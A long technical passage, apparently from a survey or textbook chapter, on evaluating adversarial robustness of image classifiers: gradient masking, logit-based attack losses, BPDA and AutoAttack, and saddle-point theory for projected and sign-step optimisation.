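Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence by dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and running 100 steps of PGD on each version. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits made the same attack far more effective without changing any of the classifier's decisions. In their main evaluation, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left the original network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below the 81.30% on unaltered images. With a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, accuracy fell to 41.16%.

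Ordinary training can cause the same problem without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained networks to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. The task is easy, and the networks become extremely confident. One image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and its computed gradient was exactly zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 had a nonzero gradient. On one ResNet-20, all 1,000 test images had a zero gradient at the first step of PGD. The next table shows that network's robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with two losses.

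| Budget | Cross-entropy | Difference between the two logits |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can turn an empty bubble into a filled one, so the true robust accuracy in the last row must be zero. Yet the cross-entropy attack failed on every image. Mahmood and colleagues add that a random start does not always solve this, because zero gradients are so common on these networks that the search can reach another one after its first step.

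### Losses that work on the logits directly

The loss that Mahmood and colleagues used is the two-class case of the Carlini-Wagner loss. For any number of classes, the untargeted version is

CW = −z_y + max zᵢ,

where the maximum is over the wrong classes. This is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded. Its gradient is the difference between two logit gradients and has no probability in front of it, so high confidence does not shrink it. Dividing the logits by 10 divides the loss and its gradient by 10, which leaves a sign step unchanged. Only an extreme rescaling, one that pushes the numbers out of the computer's range, could still mask the gradient.

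Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, removes even that dependence:

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. For the cat picture's logits of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, the loss is −1/3, and it remains −1/3 if we multiply all three by any positive number. The loss needs at least three classes, which is why Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator. The targeted version replaces the highest wrong logit with the target's and puts the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits in the denominator, so it needs four.

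A loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits can still give a poor search direction. On a correctly classified image, the weight that DLR gives to the correct logit's gradient is proportional to the gap between the second- and third-highest logits. For (30, 0, 0) this gap is zero, so the correct logit's gradient doesn't contribute to the first step, which only pushes the two wrong logits apart.

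Targeted attacks have a further difficulty. The targeted Carlini-Wagner loss compares the target's logit with the highest of the others, so each step pushes down only one rival. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Gradient Descent*, give an example in which two rival classes took turns in the lead until the attack ran out of steps. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, 226 of 512 images had some budget at which the prediction changed to the same class at least ten times. Their minimal-difference loss pushes down all the leading rivals at once. The attack minimises

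MD = Σ max(0, zᵢ + δ − z_t),

where t is the target class and δ is a tiny constant for breaking ties. If the target's logit is 1.0 and the others are 2.0, 1.9 and 0.5, the first two contribute 1.0 and 0.9 and the last contributes nothing. Auto-PGD found 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples with this loss than with the others, depending on the dataset and the network.

| Loss | Adding a constant to all logits | Multiplying all logits by a positive constant |
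|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No effect | Can make the gradient vanish |
| Carlini-Wagner | No effect | Rescales the gradient but keeps its signs, except at extremes |
| DLR | No effect | No effect |
| Minimal-difference | No effect | Like Carlini-Wagner, apart from δ |

Croce and Hein measured how much the choice of loss changes average robust accuracy on the 43 defended networks they had used to compare step sizes.

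| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Under Auto-PGD, switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average accuracy by 5.5 points, while switching from the fixed step to Auto-PGD lowered it by one or two points at most. The two logit-based losses, Carlini-Wagner and DLR, gave similar averages, but on individual networks Carlini-Wagner left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

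Most of DLR's gain over cross-entropy comes from networks that mask their gradients. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, untargeted DLR was the weaker of the two, leaving 46.03% accuracy after five restarts, compared with 44.75% after a single run with cross-entropy. Targeting nine classes in turn with the targeted version of DLR lowered accuracy to 44.28%. Under the 2-norm, the losses hardly differed on any of the networks tested.

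Lin and colleagues also included the budget in the loss. Their attack lets pixels leave the allowed set but adds a penalty that grows with the square of the excess, so the gradient pushes them back. It found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the same minimal-difference loss, in 11% to 19% less time. However, they tuned its starting threshold separately for each defence, while Auto-PGD needs no such tuning.

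### Defences that obfuscate the gradient

Changing the loss does not help if the problem is deeper in the model. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied defences whose design necessarily degrades the gradient, and distinguished three kinds of obfuscated gradient.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence includes a non-differentiable operation. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Raising a pixel from 0.62 to 0.63 changes nothing, because both round to 0.6, but at 0.65 the rounded value jumps to 0.7. The derivative is therefore zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined.

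The remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), uses the real defence to compute the network's output and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. Rounding barely changes a pixel, so the backward pass can treat the pixel as unchanged. The program rounds the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, and applies that gradient to the unrounded one. After several steps the pixel passes 0.65 and the classifier receives a different value. Because the gradient is approximate, the attack often needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the real operation. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both passes, the attack was many times less effective or failed completely.

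"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers had reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training. BPDA reduced that to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves alone. The designers' own results had already suggested that the 80% figure was too high, because examples transferred from another network lowered accuracy to 67%, so an attacker without access to the network did better than one with full access.

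Random gradients arise when the defence changes the image or the network randomly at every use. One defence resized each image to a random size and padded it at random. A gradient computed for one draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation. This works because the gradient of the average output is the average of the gradients. The strongest attack the defence's designers tried optimised against a small fixed set of random patterns and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack on more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier all ten times it was tried.

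Gradients can vanish or explode in defences that run a network repeatedly, for example to clean up the image before classification. The chain of computations becomes so long that the product of its derivatives is far too small or far too large. An attacker can again use BPDA, or search over a different variable. If the defence maps every image to the output of an image generator, the attacker can search over the generator's input, because the defence should leave the generator's own outputs unchanged.

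Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks fully broke six of those, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy because its imperfect clean-up step disturbed adversarial examples that a perfect one would have left unchanged. The other two defences used adversarial training and were as robust as claimed.

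### AutoAttack

BPDA and averaging require the attacker to study each defence. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed test, instead runs four different attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps
- Auto-PGD with targeted DLR, aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, aimed at the same nine classes
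- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random, keeps the changes that help, and uses no gradient at all

The attacks fail in different cases because they depend on different things. The table shows the robust accuracy of six defended networks under each attack.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
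| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Level-set control | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Modified training loss | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Cross-entropy fails on the third and fourth networks, but a different loss or a gradient-free search shows that they have little robustness. The last defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the network's output jump as the input changes. No choice of loss fixes this, so Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, does best. On the CIFAR-10 network with ordinary adversarial training, the gradient is reliable and Square Attack is the weakest of the four attacks. Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four, staying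 within 12 points of the best attack on all 49 deterministic networks. Cross-entropy was up to 89 points behind the best, and FAB up to 59.

AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of eight of those networks to more than 30 points below what their designers had reported. Only one of the designers' own attacks did better, by 0.03 points, and it used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. For classifiers with random components, Croce and Hein average each gradient over 20 draws and omit FAB, because the adversarial inputs it finds are so close to the decision boundary that they often fail on a new draw. This version reduced accuracy to at least 10 points below the reported figure in seven of nine cases. The attack using cross-entropy loss worked best on these classifiers because it keeps lowering the network's confidence in the correct class after the first mistake, so the mistake persists across more of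 the draws.

AutoAttack remains a standard test in 2026. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports the result of each attack in AutoAttack separately and cites the weakness of Square Attack as a sign that the gradients are sound. However, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses "AutoAttack" to mean only the cross-entropy attack, which had the worst failures in Croce and Hein's comparison.

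### What adapted attacks find beyond it

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. When they gave Square Attack ten restarts and twice as many queries on the k-winners-take-all network, accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0% (on a sample of 500 images), well below the full AutoAttack result. The small gains of Liu and colleagues' attack over AutoAttack suggest that AutoAttack misses far fewer adversarial inputs on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

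AutoAttack uses class logits, which some systems don't produce. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes one such system, which detects product defects by comparing images with a few normal examples. An attack that combined BPDA with averaging over ten random shifts lowered the system's detection scores by 5 to 10 points more than 20-step PGD did in most comparisons, but it was slightly weaker on one dataset. Under this attack, the system scored 67.1%, 62.5% and 55.4% on three datasets, and random guessing would score 50%.

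The measured robustness of defences that process an image before classifying it still depends heavily on who attacks them. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that JPEG compression and a defence made of random transformations kept less than 10% accuracy on two networks against attacks that used BPDA and averaging. DRIFT, the paper's new defence of the same general type, kept over 50%. However, DRIFT's designers ran those attacks themselves, and earlier designers had also claimed robustness to adapted attacks for the defences that were broken in 2018.

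A substitute gradient can even work better than the true one. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and reconstruct the image. One of them showed classic gradient masking, and adapted attacks broke it. Against defences with more realistic reconstructions, the true gradient was usually the best or nearly the best choice, which suggests that masking does not explain their robustness. At a budget of 16/255, however, a separate network that imitated the reconstruction sometimes gave a more useful gradient, perhaps because such large changes push the image outside the range where the compressor works well.

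Averaging gradients removes random noise, but not an error that a defence adds in the same direction every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that adds such an error, aimed at attackers who can only query the model. The defence withstood averaging and an attack designed to learn its pattern. The averaging result is weak evidence of robustness, since averaging could not have removed the error. An attacker who knows how the defence works might be able to correct for the error.

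### Tests for masking, and what they miss

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, and evaluators have added others. Each comes from comparing two attacks whose results should fall in a known order.

| Comparison | Sign of masking | How masking can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| One step and many steps | One step breaks more images | Both attacks may use the same faulty gradient |
| Small and large budgets | Accuracy does not fall as the budget grows | Accuracy can fall steadily and still be too high throughout |
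| No budget | Some images survive | Large moves can carry the search out of a flat region that traps it at the usual budget |
| Random changes and gradient attack | Random changes break images that the gradient attack did not | Random changes rarely break anything |
| Gradient-free or transferred attack and gradient attack | The attack without the gradient breaks more | It may be too weak to beat even a badly impaired gradient attack |
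| Several losses | One loss breaks far more images | A faulty operation inside the network can spoil every loss |

The ballot networks fail the tests that vary the budget. With cross-entropy, one ResNet-20 kept 16.8% accuracy at 4/255 and 64.7% at 16/255, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

Other networks pass a test but still turn out to be weak. One CIFAR-10 network from Wang and Zhang's bilateral adversarial training kept 59.09% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 64.22% under Square Attack. The gradient attack was stronger than the gradient-free one, as it should be, yet the full AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 29.35%. More steps strengthened the attack on the networks with logit penalties that Mosbach and colleagues broke, so those networks would also have passed a test for that. The warning sign was that accuracy kept falling as steps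 were added, instead of levelling off.

An evaluation is more useful when it varies several parts of the attack at once. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) runs its attacks for up to 500 steps and with three kinds of loss, and reports that its defence outperforms the alternatives throughout. This makes a simple failure of cross-entropy unlikely, but all of these attacks still follow the network's gradient. Zimmermann and colleagues' test plants adversarial examples and checks whether the attack can find them. It covers more causes of failure because it doesn't depend on guessing the cause in advance.

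Gradient masking still affects current evaluations. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that attacks on defences that clean images with a diffusion model computed incorrect gradients until other researchers corrected the method. It also reports that certain training settings cause masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, and make it seem more robust than it is. No single evaluation procedure yet covers deterministic models, randomised models, models with several kinds of input, and AI agents.

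### Recent claims of robustness

Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network guesses a label, sometimes at random, and is rewarded if the guess is right. On CIFAR-10, a small network's accuracy under PGD rose from 5% with ordinary training to 56%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell by only 2 to 3 points. But adversarial examples made on an ordinarily trained network still fooled it. Zou and colleagues conclude that the training makes the gradients smaller and less stable without removing the adversarial examples, so the 56% mostly measures how badly PGD works on this network.

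A network trained with both reinforcement learning and adversarial training kept 36.27% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, compared with 24.87% after adversarial training alone. Some of that difference could be gradient masking, since reinforcement learning shrinks the gradients that this attack uses. The combined network also did best under transferred attacks and Square Attack, which is better evidence of a real gain because neither uses the network's own gradients.

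Yadav and colleagues make a broader claim for kernel machines, which classify an image by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, one such classifier kept 73.4% accuracy at a budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained neural network. To check for masking, they used SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the loss alone. SPSA randomly raises or lowers each pixel by a small amount α, measures the loss, measures it again with every change reversed, and divides the difference by 2α. This gives the slope of the loss in that direction, and averaging over many directions estimates the gradient.

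SPSA revealed gradient masking in classifiers that approximate a Laplacian kernel with random features, where it reduced robust accuracy much further than the gradient attacks did. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the extremely high frequencies sometimes drawn for these features, which make the exact gradient change erratically from point to point. SPSA smooths out these fluctuations because it compares points a short distance apart. The researchers found no sign of masking in the other kernel machines.

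However, all of their attacks, including SPSA, maximise cross-entropy. If that loss is flat to within rounding error, SPSA gets the same value at both points it compares, so its gradient estimate is also zero. The check can therefore detect an erratic gradient but not a vanished one. They regard their attacks as adequate because kernel machines should have smooth losses, but a smooth loss can also be nearly flat. A Gaussian kernel's gradient shrinks rapidly with distance from the training images, especially when the kernel is narrow. Narrower kernels appeared more robust, which could reflect real robustness or a weaker attack. Rerunning the attacks with a logit-based loss would help to tell which.

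*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* reports 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under the randomised version of AutoAttack, using a network of units that behave like coupled oscillators and no adversarial training. The leading RobustBench model reaches 75.28%, but on a different version of the test. The paper's evaluation averages gradients over 20 draws and includes Square Attack, longer runs of PGD and examples transferred from a ResNet-50. These checks address randomness and some forms of masking, but none of them replaces the backward pass through the oscillators with a smoother substitute, and examples from a network of such a different design might transfer poorly. Robust accuracy also drops sharply when each oscillator has four dimensions instead of two, even though accuracy on ordinary images improves. Until someone attacks the oscillators directly, it is hard to know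 whether the two-dimensional version is more robust or only harder to differentiate.

Quantum classifiers may be a case in which obtaining the gradient takes much more work than classifying an input. *When cheap gradients fail* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that compute their scores by running a quantum circuit and measuring the result. On an ordinary computer, computing a gradient takes at most about five times as much work as one classification, however many inputs there are. On a quantum device, the attacker has to estimate each of the gradient's d entries, one per input, separately from repeated noisy measurements. With s measurements per entry, the total error in the gradient grows as √(d/s). To keep the direction equally accurate as d grows, s must grow in proportion to d, so the total number of measurements, ds, grows as d². If the 2-norm budget grows as √d,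 as is natural for larger images, the total grows as d to the power 2.5. In simulations with up to 784 inputs, it grew roughly as d³ because the gradients themselves became smaller.

Averaging still works here, but every measurement requires another run of the quantum circuit. A software defence that adds random noise doesn't offer the same protection, because averaging removes that noise with little computation. However, an attacker who knows the quantum circuit and can simulate it on an ordinary computer gets the exact gradient with as little computation as usual. Li and colleagues simulated circuits of at most ten qubits and ran four-qubit circuits on an IBM quantum processor. They point out that a sensible attacker would simulate circuits of these sizes instead of measuring them.

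## Saddle points, and what projection does to the usual guarantees

A search can also stall where the gradient is accurate. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, so a gradient step doesn't move the search, even though some direction leads to better values. Theorists have proved that gradient methods almost always escape saddle points, and that they do so quickly with a little added noise. Most of these proofs assume an unconstrained search, but an attack must stay in its allowed set, and projecting onto that set can invalidate the guarantee.

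The theory papers minimise a function f, and the examples here do the same until they return to attacks.

### Stationary points with and without limits

Without constraints, a first-order stationary point is any point where the gradient is zero. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, and dᵀHd measures the curvature of f in the direction d, which is positive where f bends upwards and negative where it bends downwards. A first-order stationary point is a strict saddle point if at least one direction has negative curvature, and a second-order stationary point otherwise.

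The function x₁² − x₂² has a strict saddle at the origin because its second derivative along x₂ is negative there. The function x₁² − x₂⁴ also has a saddle at the origin and decreases along x₂, but the saddle is not strict. Its second derivative in that direction is zero at the origin, so the curvature there can't be used to find the way down.

For a search confined to a convex set C, Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Escaping Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization*, use the standard conditions. A point x* is first-order stationary if

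∇f(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in C,

which means that no permitted move lowers f to first order. It is second-order stationary if, in addition,

(x − x*)ᵀH(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in C with ∇f(x*)·(x − x*) = 0.

A strict saddle meets the first condition and fails the second. The second condition applies only to moves with zero slope, because f rises at first along every other permitted move.

The unconstrained definition of a second-order stationary point does not work for constrained problems. *HOUDINI* (Avdiukhin and Yaroslavtsev, 2023) gives the example of −½‖x‖², which curves downwards in every direction at every point. No point would meet the definition, although on a square centred at the origin the function has minima at the corners.

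The constrained definition suits a box better than a 2-norm ball. Take f = −x₁ − 5x₂² on the disc of radius 1, at the point (1, 0). Every other point of the disc has a smaller x₁, so every permitted straight move has a positive slope and the second condition holds trivially. But f decreases along the circle away from (1, 0). The sides of a box are flat and add no curvature, so for the infinity norm only the curvature of the loss matters, as *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points out.

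### The stationarity gap

An attacker who maximises a loss can measure how far a search is from first-order stationarity. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, use the largest further increase in loss that is possible within the allowed set under a linear approximation. If the search has reached xₜ and the gradient there is g, this is the maximum of (x − xₜ)·g over all permitted x.

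For the infinity norm, the maximum has a simple formula. Split x − xₜ into (x − x₀) − (xₜ − x₀). The first part contributes most when x − x₀ = ε · sign(g), which gives ε‖g‖₁. The second part does not depend on x. Therefore

gap = ε‖g‖₁ − (xₜ − x₀)·g.

Each pixel adds to the gap the size of its gradient entry times the distance its budget still lets it move in the direction that raises the loss. The three-pixel search from earlier, with a budget of 0.03, had moved by (0.03, −0.03, 0.02) when its gradient changed to (0.9, 0.2, 0.4). The first pixel has no room left, the second can rise by 0.06 and adds 0.012, and the third can rise by 0.01 and adds 0.004, for a total of 0.016. But this formula leaves out the valid pixel range. The third pixel is already at 1.00, the top of that range, so it cannot rise and the true gap is 0.012.

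Wang, Ma and colleagues note that the gap is zero when the gradient is zero or when every pixel is at the limit towards which its gradient points. The gap is also zero when some pixels are at those limits and the gradient is zero for all the others.

If every pixel is at its limit and has a nonzero gradient pointing outward, every small permitted move lowers the loss, so the point is a local maximum. A saddle point needs some pixels that can move without changing the loss to first order. In Yang and colleagues' seven-step attack, about 400 of an image's 3,072 pixel values were not at their limits when the attack ended.

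### How long a saddle delays a search

*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the delay with x₁² − x₂² and a step size of 1/4. The gradient is (2x₁, −2x₂), so each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. A search that starts with x₂ = 10⁻⁶ needs 35 steps to bring x₂ to 1. Starting at 10⁻¹² takes 69 steps, and even 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest number that single precision stores accurately, takes only 216. Because x₂ grows exponentially, starting very close to the saddle adds few steps, and the search fails to escape only if x₂ starts at exactly zero.

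Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved that such starts are negligible in general. Their theorem needs three assumptions:

- f has continuous second derivatives, and its gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved.
- The step size is constant and below 1/K.
- The starting point is random, from a distribution that gives no weight to sets without volume, such as a line in the plane.

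The search then has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. If all the saddles are strict and isolated and the search converges, it converges to a local minimum with probability one.

The proof first shows that, near a strict saddle, the points from which the search converges to the saddle lie on a surface without volume, which in the example is the line x₂ = 0. Points further away might still reach that surface later, so the proof then traces the search backwards. With a step size below 1/K, a step never takes two different points to the same place, so every step can be undone, and undoing it turns a surface without volume into another surface without volume.

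Later papers relaxed the assumptions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) allows stationary points that are not isolated and gradients with no overall bound K. *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) allows steps up to 2/K under an extra condition. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) covers several other methods, including coordinate descent and mirror descent, but not projected gradient descent.

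None of this limits the number of steps. One saddle adds few steps, but Du and colleagues showed that passing a series of them can be very slow. Suppose a search must pass ten saddles in turn, and a different variable leads out of each. All ten variables start at 0.1, and the search leaves a saddle when that saddle's exit variable reaches 1. At the same rates as before, the current exit variable grows by half at each step, while the variables needed later shrink by half. A long stay at one saddle therefore brings the search closer to the next, which then takes more steps to leave.

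| Saddle | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to leave it | 6 | 16 | 44 | 119 | 322 | about 47,000 |

Du and colleagues built a smooth function in d dimensions on which gradient descent, started at random in a cube, almost surely stays well away from every local minimum for a number of steps that grows exponentially with d.

### How noise restores speed

Perturbed gradient descent avoids the build-up. In the version from *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017), the search takes ordinary gradient steps until the gradient is small, then moves to a random point in a small ball around its current position and continues. It adds no further noise for a set number of steps. If f has not fallen enough by then, the search stops and returns the point it had reached before the noise. In the ten-saddle example, noise that reset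 each exit variable to about 0.01 would make every escape take about 12 steps.

For this method the gradient and the Hessian must both change at a bounded rate. Jin, Ge and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it finds an approximate second-order stationary point, where the gradient is at most τ and no direction has strongly negative curvature. The number of steps is of the order of

K(f(x₀) − f*)/τ² · log⁴(d · …),

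where f* is the minimum of f and the dots stand for quantities other than the dimension d. Without the logarithm, this is the classical bound for reaching a *first-order* stationary point. For a CIFAR-10 image, log⁴ d is about 4,200. An earlier noisy method needed at least the order of d⁴ steps, and d⁴ is about 9 × 10¹³.

The method works because the starting points that remain stuck form a thin, slightly bent disc inside the ball. Two points that differ along the escape direction by more than a tiny distance cannot both be stuck, so the disc takes up little of the ball's volume and a random point is unlikely to fall in it. In their later paper, Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues obtain a similar bound with noise at every step and call strict saddles "computationally benign" for gradient methods. Both results are for unconstrained searches, and the 2017 paper describes constraints as an open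 problem.

### What one linear limit changes

Nouiehed, Lee and Razaviyayn (2018), in *Convergence to Second-Order Stationarity for Constrained Non-Convex Optimization*, showed that a single linear limit is enough to break Lee and colleagues' guarantee. Their example is

minimise f(x, y) = −xy·exp(−x² − y²) + ½y² subject to x + y ≤ 0.

Near the origin the exponential is almost 1, so f is close to −xy + ½y². The gradient at the origin is zero, and the Hessian there has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 1). In the permitted direction (−1, −1) the curvature is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so the origin is a strict saddle. Moving from the origin to (−0.1, −0.1) lowers f from 0 to about −0.0048. Along the limit, where y = −x, f equals x²·exp(−2x²) + ½x² and is lowest at the origin.

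Suppose projected gradient descent starts at (0.5, −0.5) with a step size of 0.5. The gradient there is (0.152, −0.652), so the step leads to (0.424, −0.174), which breaks the limit. The projection moves the point straight back to the line, to (0.299, −0.299). At every later step, the negative gradient again points partly across the limit and the projection removes that part, so the search slides along the line towards the saddle. The value of x falls from 0.299 to 0.122, 0.034 and 0.009, towards zero.

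The search can also converge to the origin from a start off the line. From (0.45, −0.50), which is inside the allowed set, the first step also crosses the limit, and the projection puts the point on the line at (0.267, −0.267). Nouiehed and colleagues prove that, for every constant step size below 2/3, the search converges to the origin from every point in some small square next to (0.5, −0.5). The square has positive area, so a random start can fall in it.

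Lee and colleagues' proof fails here because it requires each step to be reversible. Projection maps a region of positive area beyond the limit onto a line, which has zero area, so many points land in the same place and the step cannot be reversed.

However, the trap depends on the coincidence that the gradient is exactly zero at a point exactly on the limit. Adding the small slope 0.01(x + y) to f removes the trap, because the search then leaves the line and moves into the allowed set once x falls below about 0.02. Subtracting the same slope makes the origin a local minimum, so stopping there is correct. In either case the origin is no longer a strict saddle.

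This example suggests that adding noise can help a projected search escape, although Nouiehed and colleagues conjecture from it that noise would not help. If noise moves the search from the origin to (−0.001, −0.001), the following gradient steps take it further away. For the approximation −xy + ½y² and short steps, about 71% of random directions lead to escape, including those that cross the limit before the projection returns them to the line. The conjecture is more plausible in many dimensions, where few directions may be both permitted and downhill. No method can be fast in every case, since even checking second-order stationarity under many linear limits is NP-hard.

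### Methods that escape under limits

Mokhtari and colleagues' method alternates between two phases. The first runs a first-order method, such as projected gradient descent, until the search is nearly stationary. The second looks for the permitted zero-slope move with the most negative curvature, and takes it if the curvature is negative enough. Finding that move is hard in general, so the method needs a set C on which a program can solve the problem to within a constant factor ρ of the best value. The second phase may then take a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ³.

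For m quadratic constraints, ρ = 1/m² can be guaranteed if the Hessian satisfies a certain condition. A 2-norm budget is one quadratic constraint, so ρ would be 1 if pixel values had no range limit. The infinity norm constrains each pixel value separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so 1/ρ³ is about 8 × 10²⁰, which makes the guarantee useless.

A search can also stop too early if it checks for negative curvature only along moves with exactly zero slope. Nouiehed and colleagues give an example with three variables in which the search approaches a strict saddle while the test finds almost no negative curvature. At a nearby point, lowering the third variable by t changes f by 0.005t − 2t². The test excludes this move because f rises at first, even though f falls below its starting value once t exceeds 0.0025. Their algorithm allows a small positive slope. At each step it computes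 the best first-order move and the best curvature move, and takes whichever is predicted to lower f more. Finding the best curvature move is still a hard problem, and is practical only for special constraint sets, such as those defined by a few linear constraints.

Avdiukhin and Yaroslavtsev use gradients alone. For k linear limits, their algorithm tries every possible set of limits that might hold exactly at the point it should move to. With a set treated as fixed, the problem resembles one without limits, and the algorithm can look for an escape direction in the usual way. Because it tries every set, its running time grows as d³ · 2ᵏ, which is polynomial in d if k grows no faster than log d. But an infinity-norm box has two limits per colour value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image, and 2 to that power has 1,850 digits.

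Other researchers, whose work Avdiukhin and Yaroslavtsev review, avoid the difficulty by changing the definition. They treat every constraint that the current point touches as fixed and check curvature only in the remaining directions. This check is easy to compute, but it would accept the origin in Nouiehed and colleagues' example, because the only remaining direction is along the line x + y = 0, where the curvature is positive.

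For many attacks the simpler check would be enough. If every pixel at a limit has a nonzero gradient pointing outwards, moving it back lowers the loss to first order, so only changes to the free pixels can reveal a saddle. The problem is hard when many pixels at their limits have zero gradients.

### How far the theory applies to attacks

The theorems assume smooth functions, but many image networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logits of such a network are linear within each of many small regions, and their gradient changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions. Because of these jumps, no finite K satisfies the smoothness assumption, so the theorems do not apply.

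Within one region, the margin has no curvature. The cross-entropy loss of linear logits never curves downwards, so wherever its gradient is zero for the free pixels, moving them within the region cannot lower the loss. Saddles with downward curvature for the free pixels can therefore occur only where regions meet, and the slope need not shrink near them. For example, |x₁| − |x₂| has a saddle at the origin, but its slope along x₂ is equally steep at every distance from the origin, so the search does not stall nearby.

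Most infinity-norm attacks also take sign steps, and results about gradient steps do not carry over to them in either direction. Nouiehed and colleagues' trap can hold a gradient search and release a sign search. Turning their plane by 45° makes the slanted limit an upper limit on one variable, like the limit on a pixel. Near the saddle, the problem becomes

minimise −¼u² − ½uv + ¾v² subject to u ≤ 0.

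From (0, 0.035), gradient steps move along the limit to the origin and stay there. Sign steps of 0.01 take v to 0.005 and then past zero to −0.005. There the negative gradient points away from the limit, so u falls to −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03 and the search escapes.

The function xy shows the opposite. It is x₁² − x₂² rotated by 45° and rescaled, and gradient descent escapes its saddle from almost every start. But with sign steps of 0.01, a search that starts at (0.003, 0.006) moves to (−0.007, −0.004) and back forever. If the step size is a quarter of the budget and the start is uniformly random, one run in eight ends in such a cycle. Continuing from the better of the two points with half the step size lets half of the trapped runs escape. This two-variable example doesn't show how often such cycles occur with thousands of pixels, and the cycles that Doldo and colleagues observed were all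 at the edge of the allowed set.

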